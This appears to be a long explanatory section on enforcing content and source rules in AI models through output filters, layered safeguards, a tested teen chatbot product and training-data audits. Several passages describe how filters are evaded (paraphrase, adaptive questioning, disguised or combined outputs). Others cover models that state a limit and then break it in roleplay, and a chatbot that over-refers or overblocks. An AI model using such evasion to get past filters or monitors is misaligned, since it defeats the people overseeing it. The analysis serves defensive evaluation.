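A policy-reading model needs no such examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a written policy and a text, reasons about whether the text complies, and gives a verdict. The parent's detailed betting rule could serve as the policy almost unchanged. The model also shows its reasoning, which helps a developer find unclear wording, although that reasoning can contain invented content.

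These models are slower and cost more to run. OpenAI also says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant text and a larger reasoning model to review it. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power.

A filter that explains its verdict can also help the model correct its answer. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) used a policy-reading filter to show a small model which instructions it had broken, then let the model try again. The share of tasks in which it followed the instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. For the pupil's question about odds, a rewrite that drops the tip and keeps the arithmetic is much better than withholding the whole answer.

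### Accuracy on unfamiliar rules

A school will probably write rules that were not in the filter's training data, so the most useful tests also use new rules. Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard on 40,000 policies built from about 5,000 rules, such as "Do not give discounts". They then tested it on 543 conversations with different rules. Its largest version scored an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o mini and 13.1% to 51.1% for five earlier filters. Most of those filters had learned fixed categories of harm, which are little help in detecting an unauthorised discount.

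In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeated this test, DynaBench, with newer models. They also built their own test, AdaptiveSafety, from 1,000 records that mostly show AI agents using tools. In the table, "caught" is the percentage of violations the filter flagged, and "correct" is the percentage of its flags that were right.

| Filter | AdaptiveSafety, caught | AdaptiveSafety, correct | DynaBench, caught | DynaBench, correct |
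|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 82.2 | 96.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.0 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.8 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 88.9 |

Each specialised filter was correct more often on its own developers' test. On the other developers' test, the share of correct flags fell by 19 points for AdaGuard and 26 for DynaGuard. A school therefore can't rely on a vendor's accuracy figure unless the vendor measured it on rules and text similar to the school's own.

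Accuracy also falls when a filter has to apply several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified a text correctly under every policy supplied in 46.3% of cases, and the smaller one in 43.6%. This measure is demanding because errors add up across policies. A filter that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰).

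*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the hardest of the recent tests, paired 1,000 conversations with three policies each and asked models to list exactly which rules each conversation had broken. The first policy had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed similar rules in invented terms that the model had to learn from the policy itself. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

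| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

These scores understate how well the models would block answers, because the conversations broke five or six separate rules on average and detecting one is enough to block an answer. A list of the broken rules matters more when the filter has to explain its decision or rewrite the text.

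The poor results on exceptions are still a concern because the parent's rule has exceptions too, allowing the assistant to explain odds but not recommend a bet. Giving the filter one rule at a time, along with any rules that modify it, raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on the second kind of policy from 2.0% to 42.3%. However, a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 checks per answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without checking who was making a claim or whether the text rejected it. A filter with this weakness might block the sentence "Tipsters say to back the away team, but their advice usually loses money," which the parent would want the child to read.

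### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose an AI system gives pupils a million answers, and 0.5% of them break a rule. The filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Restricted | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4,750 | 9,950 | 14,700 |
| Shown | 250 | 985,050 | 985,300 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter cuts the number of restricted answers that pupils see from 5,000 to 250. But only 4,750 of its 14,700 blocks are right, or 32%. Harmless answers outnumber restricted ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more blocks than a high success rate among the restricted ones. In general, if *q* is the share of answers that are restricted, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

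share of blocks that are right = *cq* / (*cq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

In this example, at least half the blocks would be correct only if the filter wrongly flagged no more than 0.48% of harmless answers. For at least nine in ten to be correct, the limit would be about 0.05%.

Test results can hide this problem because nearly half the examples in a typical test are violations. DynaBench has 267 conversations that break a rule and 276 that don't. GPT-5.2's figures imply that it flagged 200 of the first group and 25 of the second, so 89% of its flags were right. With the same error rates on the million answers, it would correctly block about 3,700 and wrongly block about 90,000, so only 4% of its blocks would be right. It would probably do much better in a real school, since DynaBench's cases are deliberately difficult and most homework answers don't come close to breaking any rule.

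Whether 9,950 wrong blocks are acceptable depends on their consequences. A pupil would lose about one harmless answer in a hundred, on top of the assignment material that schools' web filters already block. If the system alerts a parent instead of blocking the answer, two out of three alerts will be false, and the parent may stop reading them.

The errors also won't fall evenly on all pupils. A pupil who only asks about volcanoes may never have an answer blocked, while one writing an essay on gambling addiction may have many blocked, because those answers most resemble the material the filter is designed to catch.

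### Copied words and disclosed facts

A filter can remove all copied text and still let the information through. Liu and colleagues showed this with the 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers that they used in their labelling experiment. The models were allowed to use certain documents but not to quote them. Without a filter, they copied a run of 20 tokens from those documents in 64% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

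The researchers then added a filter that removed matching eight-word sequences. They tested it with an automated questioner that could make three attempts, adapting each one to the previous reply. Long copying fell to 0.0%, but the questioner still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the Qwen3-8B model (95% confidence interval: 36.7% to 60.8%) and 31.7% from a smaller Qwen model.

The Qwen3-8B figure depended heavily on the number of attempts. It was only 3.3% after one question, so a school that tried each question once would have thought the filter nearly perfect. Human reviewers judged that answers from another model, Phi-4, revealed a substantial amount of the source's content in 66.7% of cases without the filter and 38.9% with it.

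In the salary example, the filter blocks the file's sentence about the senior engineer but allows "Pay for the platform team's senior engineer is £71,400," which discloses the same fact without repeating eight consecutive words. If the limit were lowered to three words, the model could still rephrase the sentence, and the filter would start removing ordinary phrases such as "on the platform".

A publisher may object only to copying, and let an assistant explain what a textbook says but not reproduce whole pages. The eight-word filter then meets most of the publisher's needs. The employer, however, wants the salary kept private no matter how the assistant phrases it. When a vendor says that its filter "protects" documents, the customer should therefore find out whether the vendor tested for copied wording or for disclosed information. Only 21 of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues surveyed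 used disclosure or reconstruction of the protected content as their main measure.

### Why the filter can't enforce most source rules

An output filter can apply the parent's rule against betting advice because everything it needs to check is in the answer. It can't reliably enforce the school's ban on one website from the text alone, because a sentence such as "The bookmaker's margin on this match is 5.3%" reads the same wherever it came from. However accurate the filter is, blocking the sentence is overblocking if it came from a permitted source, and allowing it breaks the school's rule if it came from the banned site.

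A filter with copies of the barred site's pages could catch long quotations by matching their distinctive wording, but it would not catch paraphrases.

The other exception is a fact that appears in only one place. If only the salary file records that an engineer earns £71,400, an answer with the engineer's name and that figure almost certainly discloses the file's contents. The employer could give the filter a list of names and salaries and block any answer that includes a matching pair. This would catch the rephrased sentence that the eight-word filter missed, as long as the answer used the engineer's name rather than "the platform team's senior engineer". It would still miss "just over £71,000", and the list would be another copy of the salary file to protect.

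### Checking text as it appears

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a filter checks only the finished answer, readers can't see any of it until the model is done, so providers have reason to check the text in stages.

A filter that matches eight-word sequences can check an answer as it streams by holding back the latest seven words. If the next word completes a forbidden sequence, the reader hasn't seen any of it. No fixed number of words is enough for a filter that checks meaning, because it needs the earlier text each time. "They look underpriced" is harmless after a paragraph about second-hand bicycles but is a betting tip after a paragraph about Saturday's away team. An answer may also become a recommendation only in its final sentence.

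Some systems backtrack instead. Liu and colleagues describe one that returns to an earlier point and continues differently whenever the text begins to match a protected name or detail. It reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and one reported measure was still 24.3%.

A provider can also show the text immediately and check it in the background. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning model this way so that users don't have to wait, while keeping the ability to intervene. This works well for stopping a long conversation that is going wrong, but the check may come too late for a single betting tip, because the pupil can read one line before the system removes it.

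A school can also run its own filter on the text that reaches the pupil's screen. Not all filters can inspect live content, and according to SWGfL, the UK Safer Internet Centre has been adding a test to its website TestFiltering.com that shows schools whether theirs can. SWGfL accepts that an ordinary address filter may be enough if the school also monitors pupils' activity and responds quickly when something gets through.

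Gaggle (2026), a US company that sells safety software to schools, says its web filter analyses each page as it loads and blocks harmful material in Google's AI Mode, including summaries of websites that the school bars. This claim comes from a press release that includes no error rates. If the product works as described, it would be much more precise than Los Angeles's block on every AI Overview, because pupils could still read harmless summaries, such as one on photosynthesis. It would also work without Google's cooperation.

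But like any output filter, it can't enforce the school's ban on one website when the summary itself is harmless. It also works only where the school can inspect the page, which usually excludes a pupil's own phone.

### What theory rules out

Two papers argue that no output filter can be complete. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish rules about patterns in a text from rules about its meaning. A program can always check whether a listed word is present. Their first argument against checking meaning applies Rice's theorem to computer code. By this theorem, no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, so a filter can't identify all harmful code.

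Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they point out that detecting malicious software is also hard in practice. The argument has little bearing on betting advice, which a filter can judge without predicting what a program will do.

Their second argument covers ordinary text of limited length:

1. A restricted text is still restricted if it is in a disguised form that the reader can reverse.
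2. A sufficiently capable model can apply any such disguise that a user specifies.
3. The filter doesn't know which disguises the reader can reverse.
4. Any text that looks harmless might therefore be a restricted text in disguise.
5. A filter that must never let restricted meaning through has to block everything, and one that allows anything has to allow everything.

The second step is an assumption, and Glukhov and colleagues note that existing models may not satisfy it, although access to tools makes it more plausible. The argument also assumes that the filter must be certain. An ordinary paragraph about bookmakers' margins could in theory be a disguised tip, but it almost never is, so a filter that accepts a small risk can allow it.

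The argument would not apply if a school let the assistant choose only from answers that teachers have already approved. This might work for questions about school rules and term dates, but the assistant would lose most of what makes a chatbot useful.

Glukhov and colleagues add that even a filter that judges each answer perfectly can fail, because a user can combine several permitted answers into something restricted, just as a model can combine permitted pages into a betting tip. To prevent this, the filter would have to consider the pupil's whole conversation history, and it would probably block many innocent questions about football.

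Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from cryptography in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that for any language model, someone could build another with a similar running time that produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.

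The result shows that such a model can exist, but does not show that ordinary chatbots behave like it. The proof also relies on a definition of harm chosen to suit the constructed model. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their related proofs about filtering prompts are contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have often led to real attacks. Their concern is more convincing for an untrusted system whose output has consequences that are hard to foresee. One of their examples is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain clients.

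They also note that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Adults can easily recognise most betting tips, so we can infer little from the theorem about how many a good filter would miss.

An incomplete filter is still useful despite both arguments. In the example with a million answers, the filter stopped 4,750 restricted answers, even though a disguise could defeat it. Glukhov and colleagues say that providers can reduce the risk, and recommend methods from computer security such as access controls and monitoring. The theorems do give an employer a reason to keep the salary file out of an engineer's context, rather than let it in and rely on a filter to keep the figures out of the answer.

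### When a second layer multiplies protection

Adding an output filter to a rule in the prompt can greatly reduce leakage. Suppose the prompt fails on 10% of requests for betting advice, and the filter misses 5% of betting advice overall. If the two failures are unrelated, only 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, gets through. The general rule is

chance that both fail = chance that the prompt fails × chance that the filter fails when the prompt has failed.

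The last figure is often higher than the filter's overall miss rate, because the answers that get past the prompt tend to be the difficult ones. If the filter misses 40% of those, 4% of requests result in a leak, eight times the first estimate.

Both layers are likely to fail on the same answers when they rely on similar models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all ten general-purpose models did worse when policies had exceptions and worse again when the rules used invented terms. Suppose the child asks for an essay on how professional gamblers choose their bets. If the assistant treats the essay as history and includes a betting strategy, a similar model given the same wording of the rule may well approve it. Using a model from another company might help, but these results suggest it wouldn't remove the problem.

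Layers can also share faulty information. If a retrieval filter and a matching filter both use the same labels to identify protected documents, an unlabelled salary file gets past both. A filter that checks answers against the personnel office's list of names and salaries could still catch some of the figures, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

Protection is most likely to multiply when the layers fail for different reasons. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that further training can remove safeguards inside a model but leave controls outside it in place. An employer that trains a model on company manuals and accidentally undoes the developer's unlearning would therefore still have its output filter. *RePolicy* (2026), which describes another policy-reading model, advises against relying on that model alone for enforcement where the stakes are high. The paper recommends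 adding access control, logging and human oversight, none of which depends on the same model's judgement.

Each extra layer that can block an answer by itself also adds wrong blocks. If the prompt makes the model refuse 3% of harmless requests and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the remaining answers, pupils get no answer to about 4% of harmless requests (1 − 0.97 × 0.99).

A school can reduce wrong blocks by blocking only answers that two filters both flag. In the example with a million answers, suppose a fast first filter flags 98% of the 5,000 restricted answers and 5% of the harmless ones. It sends these 54,650 answers to the original filter. If that filter still catches 95% of the restricted answers it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 4,655 restricted answers and about 500 harmless ones. The share of blocks that are correct rises from 32% to 90%, but the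 number of restricted answers that pupils see also rises, from 250 to 345.

This calculation also assumes that the two filters' errors are unrelated. The harmless answers that the first filter flags will mostly be about odds, gambling addiction and football, and the second filter is also most likely to misclassify these. If it wrongly flags 10% of them instead of 1%, it blocks 4,975 harmless answers, and fewer than half of the answers it blocks are ones it should block.

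## A tested product: ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, combines several of these layers. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published on 7 October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. ChatGPT turns these on for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. In the institute's tests, the product refused explicit sexual roleplay but often failed to refer teenagers in crisis to professional help, and the homework control that parents can set was easy to exit.

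### Where each part acts

Teenagers get "the same capable ChatGPT" as adults, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, so OpenAI hasn't removed any knowledge from the model for them. The protections depend on the systems around the model and on how OpenAI has trained it to treat young users.

| Part | Where it acts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Age estimation | Before the conversation, by choosing the teen or adult version | OpenAI |
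| Safe search in Atlas, OpenAI's browser | Retrieval | OpenAI sets the default for teenagers |
| Instructions for users under 18 | Prompt | OpenAI |
| Study mode | Prompt | The teenager, with a schedule from the parent |
| "Reduce sensitive content" | Prompt or output | OpenAI, though a linked parent may turn it off |
| Quiet Hours | Access to the whole service | A linked parent |
| Parental alerts | After a worrying conversation | OpenAI |

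OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes the separate instructions and the safe search, which hides explicit links. It is less clear where "Reduce sensitive content" is applied. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, it "adds safeguards to ChatGPT's responses" on subjects such as gore, dangerous challenges and extreme dieting. That could mean an extra instruction to the model, a filter on its answers, or both.

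To use the parental controls, a parent has to link their account to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists 11 settings, all switches or schedules. A parent can turn off image generation, voice or the built-in browser, for example, but can't enter a subject or a web address to block. So there is no setting for the parent who objects to betting advice, or for one who wants to block a single website.

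OpenAI decides which subjects count as sensitive, how the model should treat users under 18 and what triggers an alert. The one content setting is on by default, so a parent can loosen OpenAI's content rules but not tighten them. The teenager can't change the settings while the accounts are linked, but can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent then gets a notice and loses the settings and the alerts.

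### How the assessment worked

The institute had already tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts from 13 July to 17 August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts from 25 August to 28 September. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each period.

In the first period, the testers used paid accounts, some for 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others for 17-year-olds without one. In the second, they added free accounts, accounts for other teenage ages, and several with a registered age of 19. They mostly kept the default settings.

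The mental-health tests used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these warranted a crisis resource, so the answers couldn't influence their judgement. Testers recorded whether each answer named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

The institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. It tested from one part of California and left out voice, image generation and group chats. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute says it keeps complete editorial independence.

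### Roleplay

ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual roleplay both in July, before the launch, and after it, so the comparison does not show that the new version improved these refusals. However, ChatGPT sometimes answered as a romantic partner when a message only implied a relationship.

The rules on violence worked less well. OpenAI's principles for users under 18 prohibit first-person violent roleplay even if it isn't graphic. When a tester asked for a scene with a father and daughter at a carnival during a shooting, ChatGPT said it would keep the violence non-graphic and then played the father. In Choi and colleagues' tests of company rules, models also often stated a limit and then ignored it. Since the scene reached the tester, any output filter either didn't cover this rule or missed the violation.

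### Crisis referrals

The table gives results for the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, run on linked accounts for 13-year-olds.

| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

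After the launch, 26% of the answers offered none of the three resources, far more than the 5% that the institute would accept. Only 6% of all answers failed to suggest a trusted adult, so at least 20 of those 26 percentage points came from answers that did suggest one, but that is poor advice for a teenager who isn't safe at home.

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six of the 201 prompts, so it could easily be chance. The changes were larger in particular subjects. After the launch, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

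ChatGPT also included a crisis resource in 27 of its answers to 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the psychiatrists judged that none of the prompts warranted one. The institute worries that teenagers who see such referrals too often may stop reading them.

The clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound. The answers were about half as long as before, but on matched prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, which is a poor fit for a 13-year-old.

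OpenAI disputes the finding on referrals. Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reports that the company says its larger-scale data shows more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be right, because the number of hotlines shown can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or raise these subjects, whereas the institute kept its prompts the same.

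### New settings or a new model?

The institute acknowledges it can't separate the effect of the teen settings from any change in the underlying model between July and late September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, in the middle of the second test period. The company says in its *Safety Overview* of the model that Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If some test accounts changed models, the new model could have improved some answers while the new settings made others worse, and neither effect would show in the averages.

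Running the same prompts on teenage and adult accounts, on the same day and with the same model, would measure the teen version's effect more directly. Comparing two linked accounts, one with "Reduce sensitive content" off, would measure that setting alone. Neither comparison would show whether a refusal came from the model's training, its instructions or a filter, because all three can produce the same words.

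The published results are more useful as a measure of the whole product than of any one layer. If one layer worked and another failed, a teenager who needed a referral and didn't get one was no better off.

### Parental alerts

Parental alerts tell a linked parent that something may be wrong, but they don't block any text. For self-harm and disordered eating, trained reviewers check the concern before OpenAI sends an alert.

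To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before the first conversation. They posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of the conversations produced an alert, although all of them included explicit disclosures.

The testers did receive four alerts during the longer tests, which ran for weeks on linked accounts for 13-year-olds. Before the launch, they sent 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource from one account and received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, they sent 251 such prompts from another account and again received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the subjects concerned. Neither gave the time of the conversation,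 which makes it harder for a parent to know how urgently to act, and no repeat alerts followed as conversations on the same subjects continued.

The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. OpenAI replied that alerts can't go out until parent and teen accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that most of the alert testing may have ended too early. The institute then found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stood by its interpretation but didn't say how many accounts were in each group.

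That number matters because the accounts that produced alerts had weeks of crisis conversations and had also been linked for weeks, so either could explain the alerts. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours help separate the two explanations. They produced no alerts, which suggests that the delay isn't the only reason new accounts failed to trigger them. A better test would link new accounts, wait a day, and compare them with accounts used for weeks of ordinary homework.

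Even that wouldn't show which step failed. Software may have missed the disclosure, or a reviewer may have decided against an alert. Alerts about eating disorders were also delayed, starting on 10 September although OpenAI had announced them on 18 August. Parents who relied on the announcement had no such protection for more than three weeks.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

None of these protections helps a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult. A user who gives an age between 13 and 17 gets the teen version. For users who give a false age, OpenAI relies on a model that estimates age from signals such as conversation topics, times of use and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that these estimates aren't perfect. An adult who is placed in the teen version can leave it by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside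 verification company.

Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats from accounts with a registered age of 19. They discussed middle-school coursework, puberty and summer camps, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT repeated the age correctly, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The stated age was in the model's context and could affect the wording of an answer, but it didn't change the account's settings.

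OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately uses several signals to estimate a user's age rather than accepting a stated one. This makes some sense, since a teacher might write "I'm 13" to see how ChatGPT explains fractions to a child. The company says that an estimate can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection while they wait, though less than in the teen version. The testers saw no change in safeguards.

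The seven-day test shows that a false birth date can keep a 13-year-old out of the teen version for at least a week, even if the child's real age comes up in conversation. It can't rule out that ChatGPT would have moved the account to the teen version later. Even a correct age estimate makes only a coarse distinction, since the testers found no detectable difference between what ChatGPT gave 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

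### Study Hours

Study mode is ChatGPT's tutoring feature, which gives hints and asks questions instead of just giving the answer. With Study Hours, a parent can choose times when new chats start in this mode. Suppose a parent sets them for 4 to 7 p.m. on school days because their child has been handing in essays that ChatGPT wrote.

During those hours, ChatGPT applies the parent's rule by putting "@study" at the start of each message in the child's message box. The child only has to delete it once per chat, with no request for confirmation, to use ordinary ChatGPT instead. In the tests, ChatGPT completed every assignment after the prefix was deleted.

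The institute tested homework requests with a set of problems about Pythagoras's theorem and a history writing task, with 40 runs on each of two accounts. With Study mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder suggesting the mode in 91% of runs, but it completed the assignment in all 80, so the reminder did not stop a child who wanted the answer. Before the launch, ChatGPT had completed about 80% of the assignments.

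Keeping the prefix didn't guarantee tutoring either. ChatGPT's menus included a "Show me the answer" option in 43% of responses to the 13-year-old with Study Hours on, and in 90% of responses to the 17-year-old who had chosen Study mode without a linked parent. If the tester didn't pick that option, ChatGPT usually guided them through the work, so Study mode did much of what OpenAI promised for a willing pupil.

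Once the child deleted "@study", the model had no instruction to tutor and did what the child asked, so the perfect completion rate isn't evidence that the model disobeys its instructions. The fault, if it is one, lies in where OpenAI put the parent's rule, so a better model wouldn't fix it.

OpenAI told Fried that the exit is intentional. After consulting education experts and teenagers, the company chose a flexible default over a hard lock. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes Study Hours as times when Study mode is "on by default", and the institute accepts that the company's help page is accurate. But the feature appears among the parental controls, next to Quiet Hours, which blocks the teenager from using ChatGPT at all unless they use a workaround the testers found. A parent could easily expect both schedules to be binding.

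Some schools can make Study mode compulsory, which parents can't do at home. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, administrators of certain ChatGPT Edu workspaces can require it in regular conversations. ChatGPT then applies it automatically, and pupils don't see a Study selector they could remove. The requirement doesn't cover Projects or GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT.

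## How well each enforcement point can be checked

From the outside, the Youth AI Safety Institute couldn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's teen settings from that of a new model. People who can examine a system's parts can learn more, most of all about retrieval, where a log can record exactly which passages the model received. Training is the hardest to check because outsiders can rarely confirm that a model never learned something. Testers can estimate how often a rule in a prompt or output filter fails, but only on the kinds of question they try.

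| Enforcement point | What someone can inspect | Who has access | What a passed test proves | What can change without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Permission rules, labels and logs of retrieved passages | Whoever runs the search | The tested passages stayed out of the context | Labels, copies of documents, search software |
| Training | The training data, if published; otherwise the model's behaviour | Mostly the developer | The attempts made did not bring out the knowledge | The model, if someone replaces it or trains it further |
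| Prompt | The wording of the rule, where disclosed | Whoever wrote that part of the prompt | Failures on similar questions are probably below a certain rate | The model version and the provider's own instructions |
| Output | The filter's verdicts on labelled examples | The provider and some customers | Miss and false-block rates for one policy, language and kind of text | The filter, its threshold and the model whose answers it checks |

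### Checking what entered the context

Because a fixed permission check is deterministic, a tester can cover every case. An office with five roles and eight document labels has 40 combinations to test, and the employer can retest them all after each software update. Nobody can test as completely a rule that depends on a model's judgement.

Such tests show that the software follows the labels, not that the labels are right. If someone checks 300 randomly chosen labels in an archive of 100,000 documents and finds no mistakes, about 1% of the labels, or 1,000 documents, could still be wrong. The same arithmetic, explained below, applies to prompts.

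The employer can test the whole route with a marker document, a fake file containing an invented fact:

1. Write a file stating that the "Larkspur allowance" is £3,217 a year, and give it the same label as the salary file.
2. Ask about the allowance from a personnel officer's account, to confirm that the search can find the file.
3. Ask the same question from an engineer's account.
4. Look for the file in the log of retrieved passages and for the figure in the engineer's answer.

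Without the personnel officer's question, a search that never finds the file would pass even if the restriction didn't work. Because the salary figure is invented, the model can't have learned it in training, so an answer that contains it must have used retrieval. But a marker tests only the routes someone tries, and it won't reveal unlabelled copies of the real salary file.

The log needs to record both what the search fetched and what reached the model, which Liu's memory tests examined. Even with a complete log, a tester who checks only who may open each document will miss a failure like the Copilot fault.

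Commercial logs also require some trust in the company that keeps them. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI models in use, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four offer some record of retrieved sources and citations, but none gives customers cryptographic proof that the record is complete and unaltered. The lack of proof matters little to an employer that keeps its own logs. A school that relies on a supplier's log has less assurance, and a parent using a chatbot usually sees only the citations, which the model writes itself.

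### Whether a document was in the training data

*ZKPROV* (2025) points out that an organisation can approve every document a RAG system uses and still not know whether the underlying model was trained only on authorised data.

The most direct check is to search the training data, but few developers publish it. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a US research nonprofit, publishes the data for its OLMo models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched about 9 terabytes of AI2's data for text they planned to use in an experiment. They removed 156 documents that shared a run of at least 40 words with it. Shorter or heavily reworded overlaps may have remained. A school could search OLMo's data for a barred website's pages in the same way, but it can't search the data behind most commercial chatbots.

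When the training data is secret, an outsider can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether it trained on a particular document. Training on a document makes the model assign slightly higher probabilities to its words. The tester therefore measures these probabilities and, ideally, compares them with those from a similar model that never trained on the document. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell a document the model trained on from one that is simply easy to predict.

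Banaei and colleagues built a nearly ideal test. They matched documents by source, length and difficulty to form 7,814 pairs, and chose one document from each pair at random. They inserted the chosen documents into the training text and repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for a model with about 1 billion weights. They used AI2's original run as the reference because it had the same text in the same order, apart from the insertions.

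A single insertion of an unseen document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The effect varied too much to identify many individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the test caught only 3.8% of used ones. Adjusting the scores and setting a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31.4%. Methods without a reference model did little better than guessing.

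A school therefore learns almost nothing from a negative result. Suppose the school thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a certain page. The basic test would come back negative for 96.2% of pages the model had trained on and 99% of those it hadn't. A negative result would therefore lower the chance from 50% to 0.962/(0.962 + 0.99), or 49.3%.

Related text also causes false alarms. Training the model on some scientific papers made it better at predicting other papers that the researchers never inserted. This improvement was nearly twice the additional improvement from inserting a paper itself. Training a model only on other betting sites could likewise make it better at predicting a page from the barred betting site.

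Collections are much easier to test, because small effects add up. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It took 14 pairs with a separate model trained from AI2's published recipe, and 87 with an earlier published version of the same model. When the researchers inserted papers several times, the test began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight insertions.

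To test a barred website this way, the school would need similar pages that the developer certainly hasn't used. It could try the site's newest pages, but they may cover different matches or have a different style. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs that never consulted the model beat published membership tests on several benchmarks. Those programs could only have relied on differences between the two groups of documents. The school would also need the probability of each token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

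Membership tests are weak evidence in a dispute over a single document. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the usual measures of their accuracy are averages, which give no formal guarantee for an individual result. It proposes instead limiting the share of false identifications across a set of documents. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) found that someone who tampers with the training data can make these tests produce false positives or false negatives.

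Even a perfect membership test would help check only the school's rule about sources. The parent wants to know whether the model gives betting advice, and can check this more directly by asking it for some.

### Proofs that a developer could supply

A developer could prove facts about its training data without publishing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a method called ZkAudit. The developer first makes a cryptographic commitment to its training data and finished weights, which works like sealing them in an envelope. It also proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later request a calculation on the committed data or weights, such as a count of pages from the barred website.

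The proof is only as reliable as the data it is based on. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies other properties of models in a similar way, assumes that the data is authentic and doesn't cover developers who forge it. It suggests that outside authentication or trusted data sources could address this problem.

ZKPROV proves that a model was trained on a particular approved dataset without revealing the dataset's contents. It doesn't verify the whole training process, which makes the proof easier to produce but less useful to someone worried about what else the developer used.

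According to *OVIG* (2026), cryptographic proofs still require a lot of computation and are hard to deploy for routine training of large models. A verifier can instead use records saved during training to rerun selected steps and compare the results, but it then needs the data and computing power for those steps.

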